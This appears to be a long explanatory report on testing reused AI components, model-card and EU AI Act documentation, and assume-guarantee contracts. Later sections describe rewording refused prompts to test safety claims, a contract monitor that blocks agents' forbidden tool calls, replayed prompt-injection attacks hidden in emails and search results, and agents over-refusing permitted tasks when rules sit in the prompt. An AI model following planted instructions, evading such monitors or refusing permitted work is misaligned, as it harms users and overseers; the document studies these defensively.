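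### Failures nobody imagined

These tests reveal a failure only if somebody thought of the right test. Ribeiro and colleagues note that although the commercial services correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, this shows only that the services were not unfair enough to fail a simple test.

The experiment with 18 testers suggests that a list of capabilities helps people imagine more failures. Metamorphic tests require the tester to think of a relation, but not of the inputs that will break it. The broadband company could delete "please" from every message it received last year and discover problems with messages that no employee would have invented. It can also add each failure that customers report to the regression suite, which prevents a repeat, but only after the failure has affected a customer.

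Ready-made benchmarks can leave some of a developer's claims about a model untested. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) collected 56 safety claims from the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Outsiders could test 29 of the claims by prompting the models. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. The safety benchmark that the researchers used contained a relevant prompt for only 17 of the 29 testable claims.

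### 312 alarms and 19 failures

The same study shows how unreliable automated grading can be. The researchers automatically reworded prompts that the models had refused. Three language models then judged whether each reworded prompt had been answered when it should have been refused, and by majority vote they flagged 312 cases. Three human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these.

In 159 of the 312 flagged prompts, the rewording had changed the meaning, so the model had no reason to refuse. Such changes were uncommon overall. In a separate sample of 150 reworded prompts, 89 percent kept the original intent, compared with 28 percent of the flagged ones. A model is more likely to answer a prompt that has become harmless, so faulty tests were overrepresented among the apparent failures. Even when most tests are sound, a developer can't assume that most apparent failures are genuine.

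The 19 confirmed cases still contradicted six of the nine claims that the researchers could test in this way. But people reviewed only the flagged cases, so the study does not show how many failures the automated judges missed. Missed failures weaken the statistics above. If a judge misses half of all failures, 59 recorded passes support a true pass rate of only about 90 percent.

Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers from models related to themselves. Commey recommends calibrating these judges against human ratings. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends combining them with fixed checks, reference answers, human review and repeated runs. A program can check a label, a date or a data format without a judge. For open-ended text, people can review every flagged answer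 and a random sample of those that passed, which would also reveal failures the judge missed.

### Who should write the tests?

The shopping site could not have tested for polite fault reports because it didn't know about the broadband company, but the broadband company can write that test itself. CheckList, PromptPex and metamorphic tests need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on components that somebody else trained. Chishti and colleagues say the developer who deploys the model should test it, since the provider doesn't publish a specification to test against.

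This shifts the work to people who hoped to save effort by reusing a component, and who may have little experience of testing. They can still start small. Participants in the CheckList experiment found serious bugs within two hours, though all had at least some training in language processing. The broadband company could also send its tests to the shopping site's developers, who could then run them before each release. Without some such arrangement, the developers have no reason to preserve behaviour that matters only to the company.

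The company can find a failure without learning how to repair it. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) observes that the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of weights, trained on data the tester has never seen. The broadband company can route messages containing "please" to a person or keep its old copy of the classifier. To correct the classifier itself, it would need suitable training examples of its own or the shopping site's help.

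## Documentation that developers get and documentation the law requires

The shopping site could have saved the broadband company some of this testing by publishing what its staff already knew about the classifier.

Researchers have proposed several standard documents for passing on such facts, including the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019. A datasheet records who collected a dataset, how, and why. An AI bill of materials lists where a model comes from, including its version, licence, training datasets and base model, in a format that programs can read. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) explains that model cards mainly describe behaviour and intended use, while bills of materials help people trace and audit what they reuse.

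Only a few of the fields in these documents bear on what a component should do. The shopping site might have filled them in like this:

| Field | Possible entry | What the broadband developer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Estimating how much shoppers like a product, averaged over many reviews | Labels for single messages may be unreliable |
| Out-of-scope use | Texts that report facts without giving an opinion | Fault reports are unsuitable inputs |
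| Known limits | Texts containing "please" nearly always come out positive | Polite complaints need a separate test |
| Test conditions | 92% agreement with the stars on held-out product reviews, none with three stars | The score does not cover customer mail |

The site's staff could have written the second entry only if they had foreseen somebody using the classifier on fault reports. The fourth entry doesn't require such foresight, because producers know what they tested. A developer who reads that the site tested the classifier only on product reviews can infer that it is untested on customer mail. Other common fields, such as the number of parameters, help a developer decide whether a model will run on the available hardware, but not predict how it will label a message about a missing cable.

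### 54 points out of 100

Erfan and colleagues wanted to know how much of this information a program can collect from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Of about 2.9 million public models, they took the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then ran a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, which reads a model's page and files, fills in a bill of materials and scores it out of 100. For each category of fields, the tool multiplies the share that is present by a weight. It adds up the results and applies a penalty factor P if too many important fields are missing:

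score = P × Σ weight × (fields present / fields in the category)

| Category | Weight | Average share present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as the file's format and serial number | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as supplier and domain | 20 | 40.0% |
| Basic information, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card, such as datasets, limits and intended use | 30 | 19.51% |
| Links to papers, code and downloads | 10 | 68.02% |

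The average score was 54.31, but a model with the lowest value observed in every category would still get most of that. Those values add up to 49.1 points (20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5), and the 5 percent penalty for missing important fields reduces the total to 46.6, which is also the lowest score in the study. The highest score was 68.7, about 22 points more.

The tool also counts a field as present if it contains anything. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Information about datasets appeared in 39 percent of the files, technical limits in 17 percent and a safety assessment in 10 percent, and no file had an entry for intended use.

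That zero probably reflects the tool more than the producers. No file had an entry for test metrics either, yet Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of the 100 Hugging Face model cards they read for *AI Transparency Atlas*. The tool evidently fails to copy some information from the cards into the files, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear. A person who read the cards would learn more than the 19.51 percent figure suggests, but a company that screens components automatically would still lack that information.

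Some of the variation comes from the producers. When a model's page named both a research paper and a dataset, 49 percent of the files included technical limits, compared with 7 percent when it named neither.

### Cards that mention a subject and cards that explain it

Mamirov and colleagues also rated how thoroughly each of their 100 cards covered each subject. They rated a subject as detailed if the card gave specific, usable information, as mentioned if it gave only a general statement, and otherwise as absent. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test metrics. About 65 percent covered safety evaluation and about 60 percent covered bias, though often superficially. Roughly 60 percent covered out-of-scope use at all, so about 40 cards gave developers no warning about unsuitable uses.

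The cards were also hard to compare. They used 947 different section names, and usage information alone appeared under 97 different names. A developer reading one card can cope with this, but a program that searches thousands of cards for a warning may miss it.

Mamirov and colleagues then designed their own scorecard, which gives safety evaluations and critical risks 45 of 100 points. Out-of-scope uses get 3 points and cyber risk gets 5. These weights may suit a regulator concerned with the most capable models, but they would be a poor guide for a broadband company choosing a classifier. A model's documentation could omit out-of-scope uses, the information the company needs most, and lose only 3 points.

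A larger audit, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, 85 percent stated a licence, and 75.2 percent had fields about safety. Only 21.2 percent referred to an acceptable use policy, a list of uses that the producer restricts or forbids. How much a card covered varied a good deal by producer. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation, so a developer can't assume that a popular model has a thorough card.

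Chae and colleagues measured coverage by searching for keywords, so a card could earn credit for the bare warning that a model "may generate harmful content". They criticise such warnings for not describing how the producer tested the model or under what conditions it failed. They also found that cards seldom disclose when another model generated the training data. This matters to a developer who uses two models to check each other, because both may have learned the same mistakes from one source.

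Developers may not see a model's usage restrictions even when they exist. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 percent of the sample, but their model cards don't mention it. Most of these models also come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights to use them for any purpose. Chae and colleagues doubt that a separate policy can take away those rights. But even an unenforceable restriction can help developers work out which uses a model is suited to.

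Having a model card has become more common. In 2022, the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face had 6.9 million downloads a month and no card (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, 2023). A year later, Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues found that the amount of documentation had not grown over time, despite new tools for writing it (*Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community*, 2024). By September 2026, 66 percent of the site's three million public models had a README file, which serves as the model card there (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). That figure counts every README, whatever it contains.

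Dataset documentation is even less complete. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an audit by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which 3.5 percent described where the data came from and 6.8 percent had a section on bias and limits. The broadband developer would therefore probably not have learned from the dataset's page that three-star reviews were missing.

None of these audits tested whether the statements in a card were true. If the shopping site had claimed 99 percent accuracy, its card would have scored as well as one with the correct figure.

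### Producers and consumers

Developers who reuse models have long complained of false claims about them. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who reused models from Hugging Face. Ten reported missing details, and nine reported models that performed differently from what their producers claimed. Some could not reproduce a producer's results even when they followed the producer's instructions and used the same data and hardware.

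*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in programs on GitHub. Each respondent chose the three greatest risks of reusing a model.

| Risk | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance does not match claims | 32.0% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete or unclear documentation | 18.0% | 31.6% |
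| Results cannot be reproduced | 28.0% | 25.3% |
| Licence violations | 14.0% | 23.2% |
| Hidden biases in outputs | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Problems with training data | 32.0% | 20.0% |

Consumers named false performance claims more than any other risk. But so few people responded that the ten-point difference between consumers and producers on that risk could easily be due to chance. Only about 7 percent of the invited producers and 5 percent of the invited consumers answered, and people who had recently struggled with a model may have been more likely to reply. Two-thirds of the consumers came from a second round of invitations aimed at recently active developers. The survey is a good source of complaints and explanations, but a weak basis for estimating how common they are.

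When asked what would help, consumers favoured a compulsory template for model cards and a requirement to disclose which models a new model builds on. Producers preferred standard names and version numbers, which make their own releases easier to manage. Both groups expected resistance to formal bills of materials. One producer compared tracking every data source and library in a complex model to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

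Only 22 percent of producers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. Of those who answered a question about obstacles, 64 percent said time pressure often or always got in the way, and 38 percent said the same of the difficulty of capturing every detail. Twenty-eight percent said there was often or always little demand for detailed documentation, although almost a third of consumers had listed poor documentation among their top risks. Consumers may be partly responsible for this impression, because when a model card lacks something, they tend to search elsewhere, run their own tests or pick another model, and the producer doesn't learn from this that anything was missing.

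Ajibode and colleagues also argue that producers often put information where consumers don't look for it. For example, 65 percent of producers put test results in the README file, while 38 percent of consumers expected them in the model card. On Hugging Face these are the same file, so part of this disagreement may be about names. The mismatch over training settings looks more genuine. Two-thirds of producers describe them in the README, while 42 percent of consumers want them in a configuration file that a program can load.

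Thin documentation does not seem to stop people from choosing a model. Forty percent of consumers found the choice easy and 9 percent found it hard. Ajibode and colleagues attribute this to effective workarounds but did not test that explanation.

### What the AI Act makes producers disclose

So far, producers have decided how much documentation to write. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of it compulsory, mainly for general-purpose models, which can competently perform many different tasks. Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that puts it on the market, and a downstream provider is a company that builds a system on it.

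Article 53 of the Act requires a model's provider to keep technical documentation up to date, including how the model was trained and tested and the results of its evaluation. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, and the provider must hand the documentation to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider must also supply downstream providers with separate documents that give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents for these documents.

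| | Annex XI | Annex XII |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | AI Office and national authorities | Companies that build on the model |
| Purpose and use | Included | Intended tasks, suitable kinds of system, acceptable use policies |
| Technical connection | Included | Input and output formats, tools needed, interaction with other software |
| Data | Included | Type, origin and curation of the data |
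| Design and training | Training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | Not included |
| Resources | Computing power, training time, energy use | Not included |

The entries on intended tasks and acceptable use in Annex XII correspond to the most useful fields of a model card. Annex XII also requires information about the testing data, but it does not list test results or known failures. Article 53 requires providers to cover limitations, but the Act does not specify how detailed that account must be. A provider could describe a limitation as vaguely as "may be inaccurate" or as specifically as "misreads weights given in pounds."

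The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, includes a Model Documentation Form. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that companies that sign the code must publish a contact for requests, answer downstream providers within 14 days, and keep every earlier version of the form for ten years. Keeping these versions could help a developer find out what a provider claimed about a model before an update. The form largely follows the two annexes, so downstream providers do not get much more when a company signs the code.

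Article 53 of the Act also exempts free and open-source models from both sets of documentation, unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful models. Providers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a model's licence must allow unrestricted use. A provider may therefore lose the exemption by forbidding certain uses in the licence, but may keep it without telling developers which uses are unsuitable. Many of the models that developers download from Hugging Face could qualify, so the duty to inform developers is weakest where the audits found the least detailed model cards.

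Article 25 deals with responsibility along the supply chain. A company that builds a high-risk system, meaning one for a sensitive purpose such as recruitment or credit, must have a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information, technical access and help it needs. A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying someone else's or by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that sets a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) give fine-tuning as another way a company that only used a model can become a provider.

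Several of these dates changed in 2026 under a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates, and the industry federation FEDIL lists employment screening among the postponed uses.

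| Rule | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for breaking those documentation rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A month after fines became possible under the Act, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face and found only 1,394 that mentioned it. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 94 percent mentioned it to claim compliance or assign responsibility, often to whoever uses the model. Few explained how the producer had complied. One producer argued that the Act did not cover its model because of a limit on computing power that appears only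 in non-binding guidance.

The low count suggests that the Act has not yet changed what developers see when they browse for a model. It is not evidence that producers are breaking the law, because many models are exempt, a card can contain the right information without naming the Act, and providers may send the Annex XII documents to customers privately.

The law's documentation requirements would not have helped the broadband company either. The shopping site's classifier performs one task, so it is not a general-purpose model, and sorting complaints about routers is not a high-risk use.

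### A bank that ranks job applicants

Recruitment systems are a harder test of the law because they are high-risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank on a design that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. Recruiters make the final decision. As the system's provider, the bank would have to prove that it met the Act's requirements, including those on risk, data, human oversight and accuracy. The paper turns these requirements into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions.

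They argue that Annex XII gives the bank too little to answer them. It offers only a general account of the model and its data, while the detailed account of training and design goes to the authorities. The argument is easier to judge one requirement at a time. The middle column below draws on the kinds of evidence in their checklist:

| What the bank must explain | What it can find out alone | What it may need from the model's provider |
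|---|---|---|
| Whether scores disadvantage some groups | Compare scores for CVs that differ only in an applicant's background | Earlier bias tests, and known gaps in the training data |
| Which parts of a CV affect the score | Delete one part at a time and score the CV again | Reasons for relevant design choices |
| How the system arrives at a score | Record its own prompts, formulas and settings | How the model processes the text |
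| What happens if the model changes | Log outputs and repeat its tests | Advance notice and access to the old version |

The bank can gather a good deal of evidence by testing even a closed model. If two CVs differ only in the applicant's first name and get different scores, the bank can see that the name affected the score without seeing any training data. But testing can't reveal a bias that nobody at the bank thought to look for, and a provider who already knows about one could tell the bank. Annex XII does not list such findings among the information providers must supply, so it is inadequate as a complete source of evidence.

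The bank may still be able to comply with the law. The annex sets only a minimum, and Article 53 also obliges the model's provider to supply enough information for downstream companies to meet their duties. If the bank can't complete its assessment without a known fact about the model, it has grounds to ask for it. The written agreement under Article 25 is another way to get it. Paul and Nandy add that the bank can rely on the provider's public summary of the training corpus instead of documenting the whole corpus itself. It must document the parts it controls, such as its own fine-tuning data and the documents the system searches.

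A bank may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company. The Act encourages the AI Office to publish model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that it had not done so. Their paper analyses the law and sets out a checklist, but it does not describe a real assessment that failed for lack of information. The recruitment rules don't apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how much evidence assessors will accept as sufficient.

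Giving the bank the Annex XI file would solve only part of the problem. The reasons it records for design choices might explain an odd pattern in the scores, but its figures on energy use and training time would not. The bank mostly needs to know how the model behaves on CVs, and the provider may never have tested that.

Providers have reason to limit what they disclose, because details of training methods, data sources and architecture could help competitors. Article 53 protects intellectual property and trade secrets. Authorities get the fuller file because they need it to supervise the provider, whereas a customer might also be a rival or work with one. Only 13 percent of the producers surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues said that competitive concerns often or always prevented complete documentation, but this is weak evidence about companies that keep their models closed, since all the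 respondents published theirs. Documentation also takes staff time, which small producers may lack.

Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding test results than for withholding training details. A provider can report that its model gave lower scores to CVs with career gaps than to otherwise identical ones without revealing how it trained the model. The bank could ask for test results first, as they are less sensitive and more useful than training details.

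### Do better cards lead to fewer failures?

These audits and surveys don't answer that question because none of them compared failures in systems built on well-documented models with failures in systems built on poorly documented ones. Erfan and colleagues counted fields, Chae and colleagues counted keywords, and Ajibode and colleagues collected opinions. Even if systems built on well-documented models had fewer failures, the reason could be that careful producers both write better cards and train better models.

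The CheckList experiment offers some indirect evidence that a card's section on known limits could help developers see where to look, since a list of capabilities helped testers in that way. But those testers had set time aside for the job, and a developer in a hurry may not open the card.

A card can also become wrong. Paul and Nandy give the example of a card that still lists a 3 percent rate of invented facts after the rate in use has risen to 9 percent. In the earlier example, the hospital's model stopped converting pounds to kilograms, and a card written for the old version would have wrongly reassured the developer. A card should therefore name the version its results apply to.

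Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment in which two groups of developers build a mail sorter on the same classifier. One group would get the site's one-line description, and the other a card with the four entries from the start of this section. The researchers could then count the fault reports each sorter misfiled and check how many developers in the second group had opened the card.

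## Assumptions and guarantees as formal contracts

A model card can contain every fact a developer needs and still leave the developer to connect them. The shopping site's card gives a score of 92 percent in one field and lists the texts for which that score means little in others. A contract makes the connection explicit as a pair (A, G), where A is the set of assumptions about a component's inputs and setting, and G is what the component guarantees when those assumptions hold.

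The hospital's dose calculator assumes that the weight field contains kilograms and guarantees that it returns the committee's maximum dose for that weight. When the updated language model passed on "93 lb" as 93, the calculator returned too high a dose. It did not break its contract, because the input violated the assumption, so the fault lies with the language model that supplied the weight.

Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, give the standard formal definition. They represent a component M as the set of all behaviours it can show. A and G are also sets, containing the behaviours that meet each statement. M satisfies the contract if

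M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

A component satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours either meets the guarantee or falls outside the assumptions, A. If no setting could meet A, any component would satisfy the contract, so a developer should read A first.

### Replacing and connecting components

One contract refines another if any component that satisfies the first can replace a component built for the second. The replacement must work wherever the old component had to work, and deliver at least as much there. In symbols, (A₁, G₁) refines (A₂, G₂) if

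A₂ ⊆ A₁ and G₁ ∪ ¬A₁ ⊆ G₂ ∪ ¬A₂

Suppose the hospital's contract for the language model assumes that the nurse states a weight in kilograms or pounds, and guarantees a figure in kilograms. A new model that also converts stones could have a contract that refines this one. The update that stopped converting pounds could not have such a contract, even though it misread fewer questions overall.

Composition gives the contract for a system built from two components:

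Assumptions: (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (A₁ ∩ ¬G₁) ∪ (A₂ ∩ ¬G₂)

Guarantees: (G₁ ∪ ¬A₁) ∩ (G₂ ∪ ¬A₂)

The guarantee is that both components satisfy their own contracts. The assumptions include A₁ ∩ ¬G₁, the runs in which the first component breaks its contract. A sound component has no such runs, so including them places no extra requirement on the outside world, and it allows a simplification. Let component 1 be the language model and component 2 the calculator. Whenever the model meets its guarantee, the calculator receives kilograms, so A₁ ∩ G₁ lies inside A₂. Every case in A₁ then falls under either A₁ ∩ A₂ or A₁ ∩ ¬G₁, so the combined system needs only A₁. The nurse has to state a weight in kilograms or pounds, and nobody has to check the calculator's assumption separately.

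The algebra also includes an operation called the quotient, which derives the contract for a missing part from the contracts for the whole system and the part that already exists. The hospital could send the derived contract to several suppliers, and any component that satisfied it would, together with the existing part, meet the system's contract.

In practice these formulas grow quickly and refer to signals that only the components exchange. Incer and colleagues built a tool that rewrites them in terms of the system's own inputs and outputs, starting with contracts made of linear inequalities. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) addresses the same problem for a class of specifications that describe behaviour over time.

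### Guarantees that hold most of the time

A contract that allows no exceptions is of little use for a learned component, since a single misread weight would break it. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) therefore attaches to the contract the probability that a run drawn from a stated distribution either meets the guarantee G or falls outside the assumptions A.

This definition counts every run that violates the assumptions A as a success. If the assumptions hold in only a tenth of runs and the component fails in half of those, it still satisfies its contract with probability 0.95. It is more useful for a developer to know how often the guarantee holds when the assumptions do, and the next example gives figures of this kind.

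A delivery robot has a detector and a planner. The detector assumes a clean lens and no falling snow, and guarantees to report every obstacle within 50 metres. The planner assumes a dry pavement, and guarantees a route at least a metre from every reported obstacle. In tests where these assumptions held, the detector met its guarantee with probability 0.98 and the planner with probability 0.95. The detector therefore fails in 2 percent of runs and the planner in 5 percent. In the worst case these are all different runs, which makes 7 percent, so both guarantees hold with probability at least

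0.98 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.93

This requires both sets of assumptions to hold, but not that the failures be independent. Independence would raise the answer only to 0.931.

The same rule produced the lower limit of 82 percent for a chain of 18 models that are each right 99 percent of the time. To guarantee 99 percent for that chain, each model would need to be right about 99.94 percent of the time. Supporting that figure for one model with 95 percent confidence takes about 5,400 consecutive tests without a failure. Vin and colleagues multiply the confidence levels of independent pieces of evidence, so 18 claims at 95 percent confidence each leave only about 40 percent confidence that all of them are true.

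### A robot that works at night

Reuse can invalidate the robot's guarantee in two ways. The simpler is to use the robot outside the assumptions A. If a developer runs it in snow, the detector's contract gives no figure, so the 0.93 is no longer justified, though the detector might still work well.

The guarantee can also fail while every assumption holds. The detector's contract doesn't mention light, so day and night both fall inside A. Suppose the detector is right 100 percent of the time by day and 80 percent at night, and a tenth of the producer's test inputs came from the night:

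0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.98

The producer's figure is correct, but a developer whose robot delivers only at night gets 80 percent without breaking any condition of the contract.

| Share of inputs at night | Detector meets its guarantee | Detector and planner both do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | at least 93% |
| 50% | 90% | at least 85% |
| 100% | 80% | at least 75% |

(The table assumes that the planner stays at 95 percent.) If a component fails on a fraction f of all inputs, and a fraction q of all inputs meet some condition, its failure rate under that condition could be as high as f/q. A component that succeeds on 98 percent of the producer's tests could therefore fail on every input of any one kind that makes up 2 percent of those tests.

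A probabilistic contract should therefore either state the mix of inputs as an assumption or give a separate figure for each condition. With separate figures for day and night, developers can put their own share of night deliveries into the sum above. Vin and colleagues use the same weighted average to combine two contracts for one component. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) applies contracts to teams of trained agents. It sets a minimum probability for each event that a contract covers, so a good result on one event can't make up for a bad result on another. But as with any test, separate figures help only with conditions that somebody has thought of.

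### Aircraft that avoid each other

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) was an early attempt to bring neural networks into this framework. Its main evidence came from 45 small networks that the US Federal Aviation Administration was considering for collision avoidance in drones. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

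The study generated 2,662,704 inputs with known correct advisories and grouped nearby inputs that shared an advisory. An automated solver then checked whether the network gave that advisory at every point in the region around each group, including untested points. The solver proved 125 regions completely safe. For 52 more, it proved only that the network never gave certain wrong advisories. Each region yields a contract. In one, the assumption A is "the input lies within 0.28 of this centre", and the guarantee G is "the advisory is clear of conflict".

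Păsăreanu and colleagues also sketched how such contracts could support a proof about a car. If the network labels every image in a region "red", and the braking system stops the car within three seconds of receiving "red", the car will stop for any red light whose image falls in that region. But a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, so small regions around known photographs are unlikely to include the next image the camera takes. For images outside the regions, the researchers recommend a monitor that makes the car do something safe. They name finding suitable assumptions and guarantees as the main challenge of the method.

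### Eight hours of simulated braking

Vin and colleagues accept that some components are black boxes, and combine proofs, tests and suppliers' guarantees. Their first case study is a simulated car with automatic emergency braking, which must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. The simulated car measures that distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median reading. The study assumes that the radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, that the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow, and that the camera has no guarantee.

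When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate. The median must then be one of those two or lie between them, so it is accurate whatever the camera returns. This proof covered 35 percent of the simulated scenes, so the researchers could use all their testing time on the other 65 percent. After eight hours, they could say with 99.8 percent confidence that the car kept its distance with probability at least 94.59 percent. Testing for the same time without the manufacturers' guarantees supported a lower limit of only 91.55 percent at the same confidence. Both limits describe the same car, so the method allowed a stronger claim about its safety without making it safer.

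In the second study, a drone flew along a wall in simulated wind. The assumed sensor guarantees covered 53 percent of scenes. Eight hours of testing on the rest supported a failure rate of at most 0.19 percent, compared with at most 0.39 percent from testing the whole drone.

Neither study included a trained model. The simulated camera added random noise to the true distance, and the drone's position sensors worked similarly. The results show that contracts can save testing effort when suppliers' guarantees are true, but these results hold only for the simulator. A real camera network may fail in patterns that random noise does not reproduce.

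The proofs are becoming faster to write. The researchers spent a long time writing the proofs for the car by hand, but Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. A program called Lean checked every proof, so it would have caught any mistake by the language model. People still had to decide what the contracts should require.

### Refunds over $42

Contracts are convenient to apply to language model agents because an agent changes the outside world only through its tool calls, which a conventional program can read. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built a monitor that checks each call against a set of contracts before the call runs. One contract requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42, so the monitor blocks a $50 refund even if the agent has approval. Because the monitor keeps a history, it can also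 enforce rules about the order and number of calls, such as a limit of two transfers.

In the main experiment, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash did 40 customer-service tasks in each of seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The written rules permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| How the rules reached the agent | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
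|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% | None |
| In the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Through a second model that judged each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Through contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

When the rules were in the prompt, the agent refused many tasks it should have done, and it refused more as the number of rules grew. With ten or more rules, it completed only 18 percent of permitted tasks. Switching to a weaker model cut the blocking rate from 94 to 45 percent when the rules were in the prompt, but the rate stayed at 98 percent under the contracts. The weaker agent completed 68 percent of permitted tasks under the contracts, down from 90 percent, because a monitor that stops a wrong action can't supply the right one.

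These results are impressive, but they apply to rules that somebody had already written down in detail. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models through the same contracts, the monitor caught 75.1 percent. Giving it perfect information about whether the agent's final action had succeeded raised the rate only to 75.4 percent. They attribute the remaining quarter to gaps in what the contracts covered.

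A second benchmark replayed attacks in which text was planted in an email or a search result to redirect the agent. Across 22 models, the contracts cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. But the monitor took its list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a developer would not have in practice. Of the attacks it missed, 82 percent involved no harmful tool call, and some of these only changed the agent's reply.

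The contracts identified unsafe records with an F1 score of 0.918 on a set of 571 records of agents at work, 301 of them unsafe. GPT-4o scored 0.744 and people scored about 0.89. Most of the cases the contracts missed depended on the meaning of a text rather than on which tools the agent had used.

Scores on the last benchmark depended heavily on which rules the contract included. Claude 3.7 reached the correct final result in all four attempts on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the field, but it never did so without breaking a rule in at least one attempt. Nearly all its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, 19 to 59 percent of tasks passed. A developer who doesn't care about the rule would learn little from the original score of zero.

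Xiao and colleagues leave the composition of contracts between agents to future work. Their monitor therefore does not yet offer a way to derive a guarantee for the whole system from guarantees for its parts, which is what made contracts attractive for the hospital.

### Three layers and a missing specification

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that safe agents need such composition in three layers. Their example is a care-home robot instructed to visit three residents and bring water if necessary. Before the robot moves, a check can establish that its plan respects the instructions and the residents' rest hours. The robot's sensors can show whether a room is off limits that afternoon only when it gets there, and whether its arm presses too hard can be checked only during the movement. Because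 the necessary information arrives at three different times, a check at any one of them can't cover everything. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

The timing argument is convincing for robots but applies less well to the broadband company's mail sorter, which has no arm to control. The argument also doesn't require three separate programs. Bensalem and colleagues accept that one program could make all three checks in turn, but they count this as the same three layers with the boundaries hidden, which makes each layer harder to audit.

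The paper's numbers are illustrative. If the layers succeed with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the robot is safe with probability at least 0.770. Measuring each layer only on plans that passed the previous ones might give 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, which still allows one run in seven to fail. Another formula in the paper adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together and wrongly presents the result, 0.830, as a lower limit. The exact probability from the same inputs is 0.826. The formula gives an upper limit, so a developer who relied on it would overstate the robot's safety.

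Real probabilities would be hard to obtain because standard statistics assume independent observations, whereas each step an agent takes depends on the ones before it. Every probability would also have to be estimated again after a producer's update. Bensalem and colleagues would like a small violation of A to weaken the guarantee only a little instead of cancelling it. That requires a measure of how far a behaviour is from an acceptable one. Such measures exist for speeds and distances, but nobody has a suitable one for the meaning of a plan written in English.

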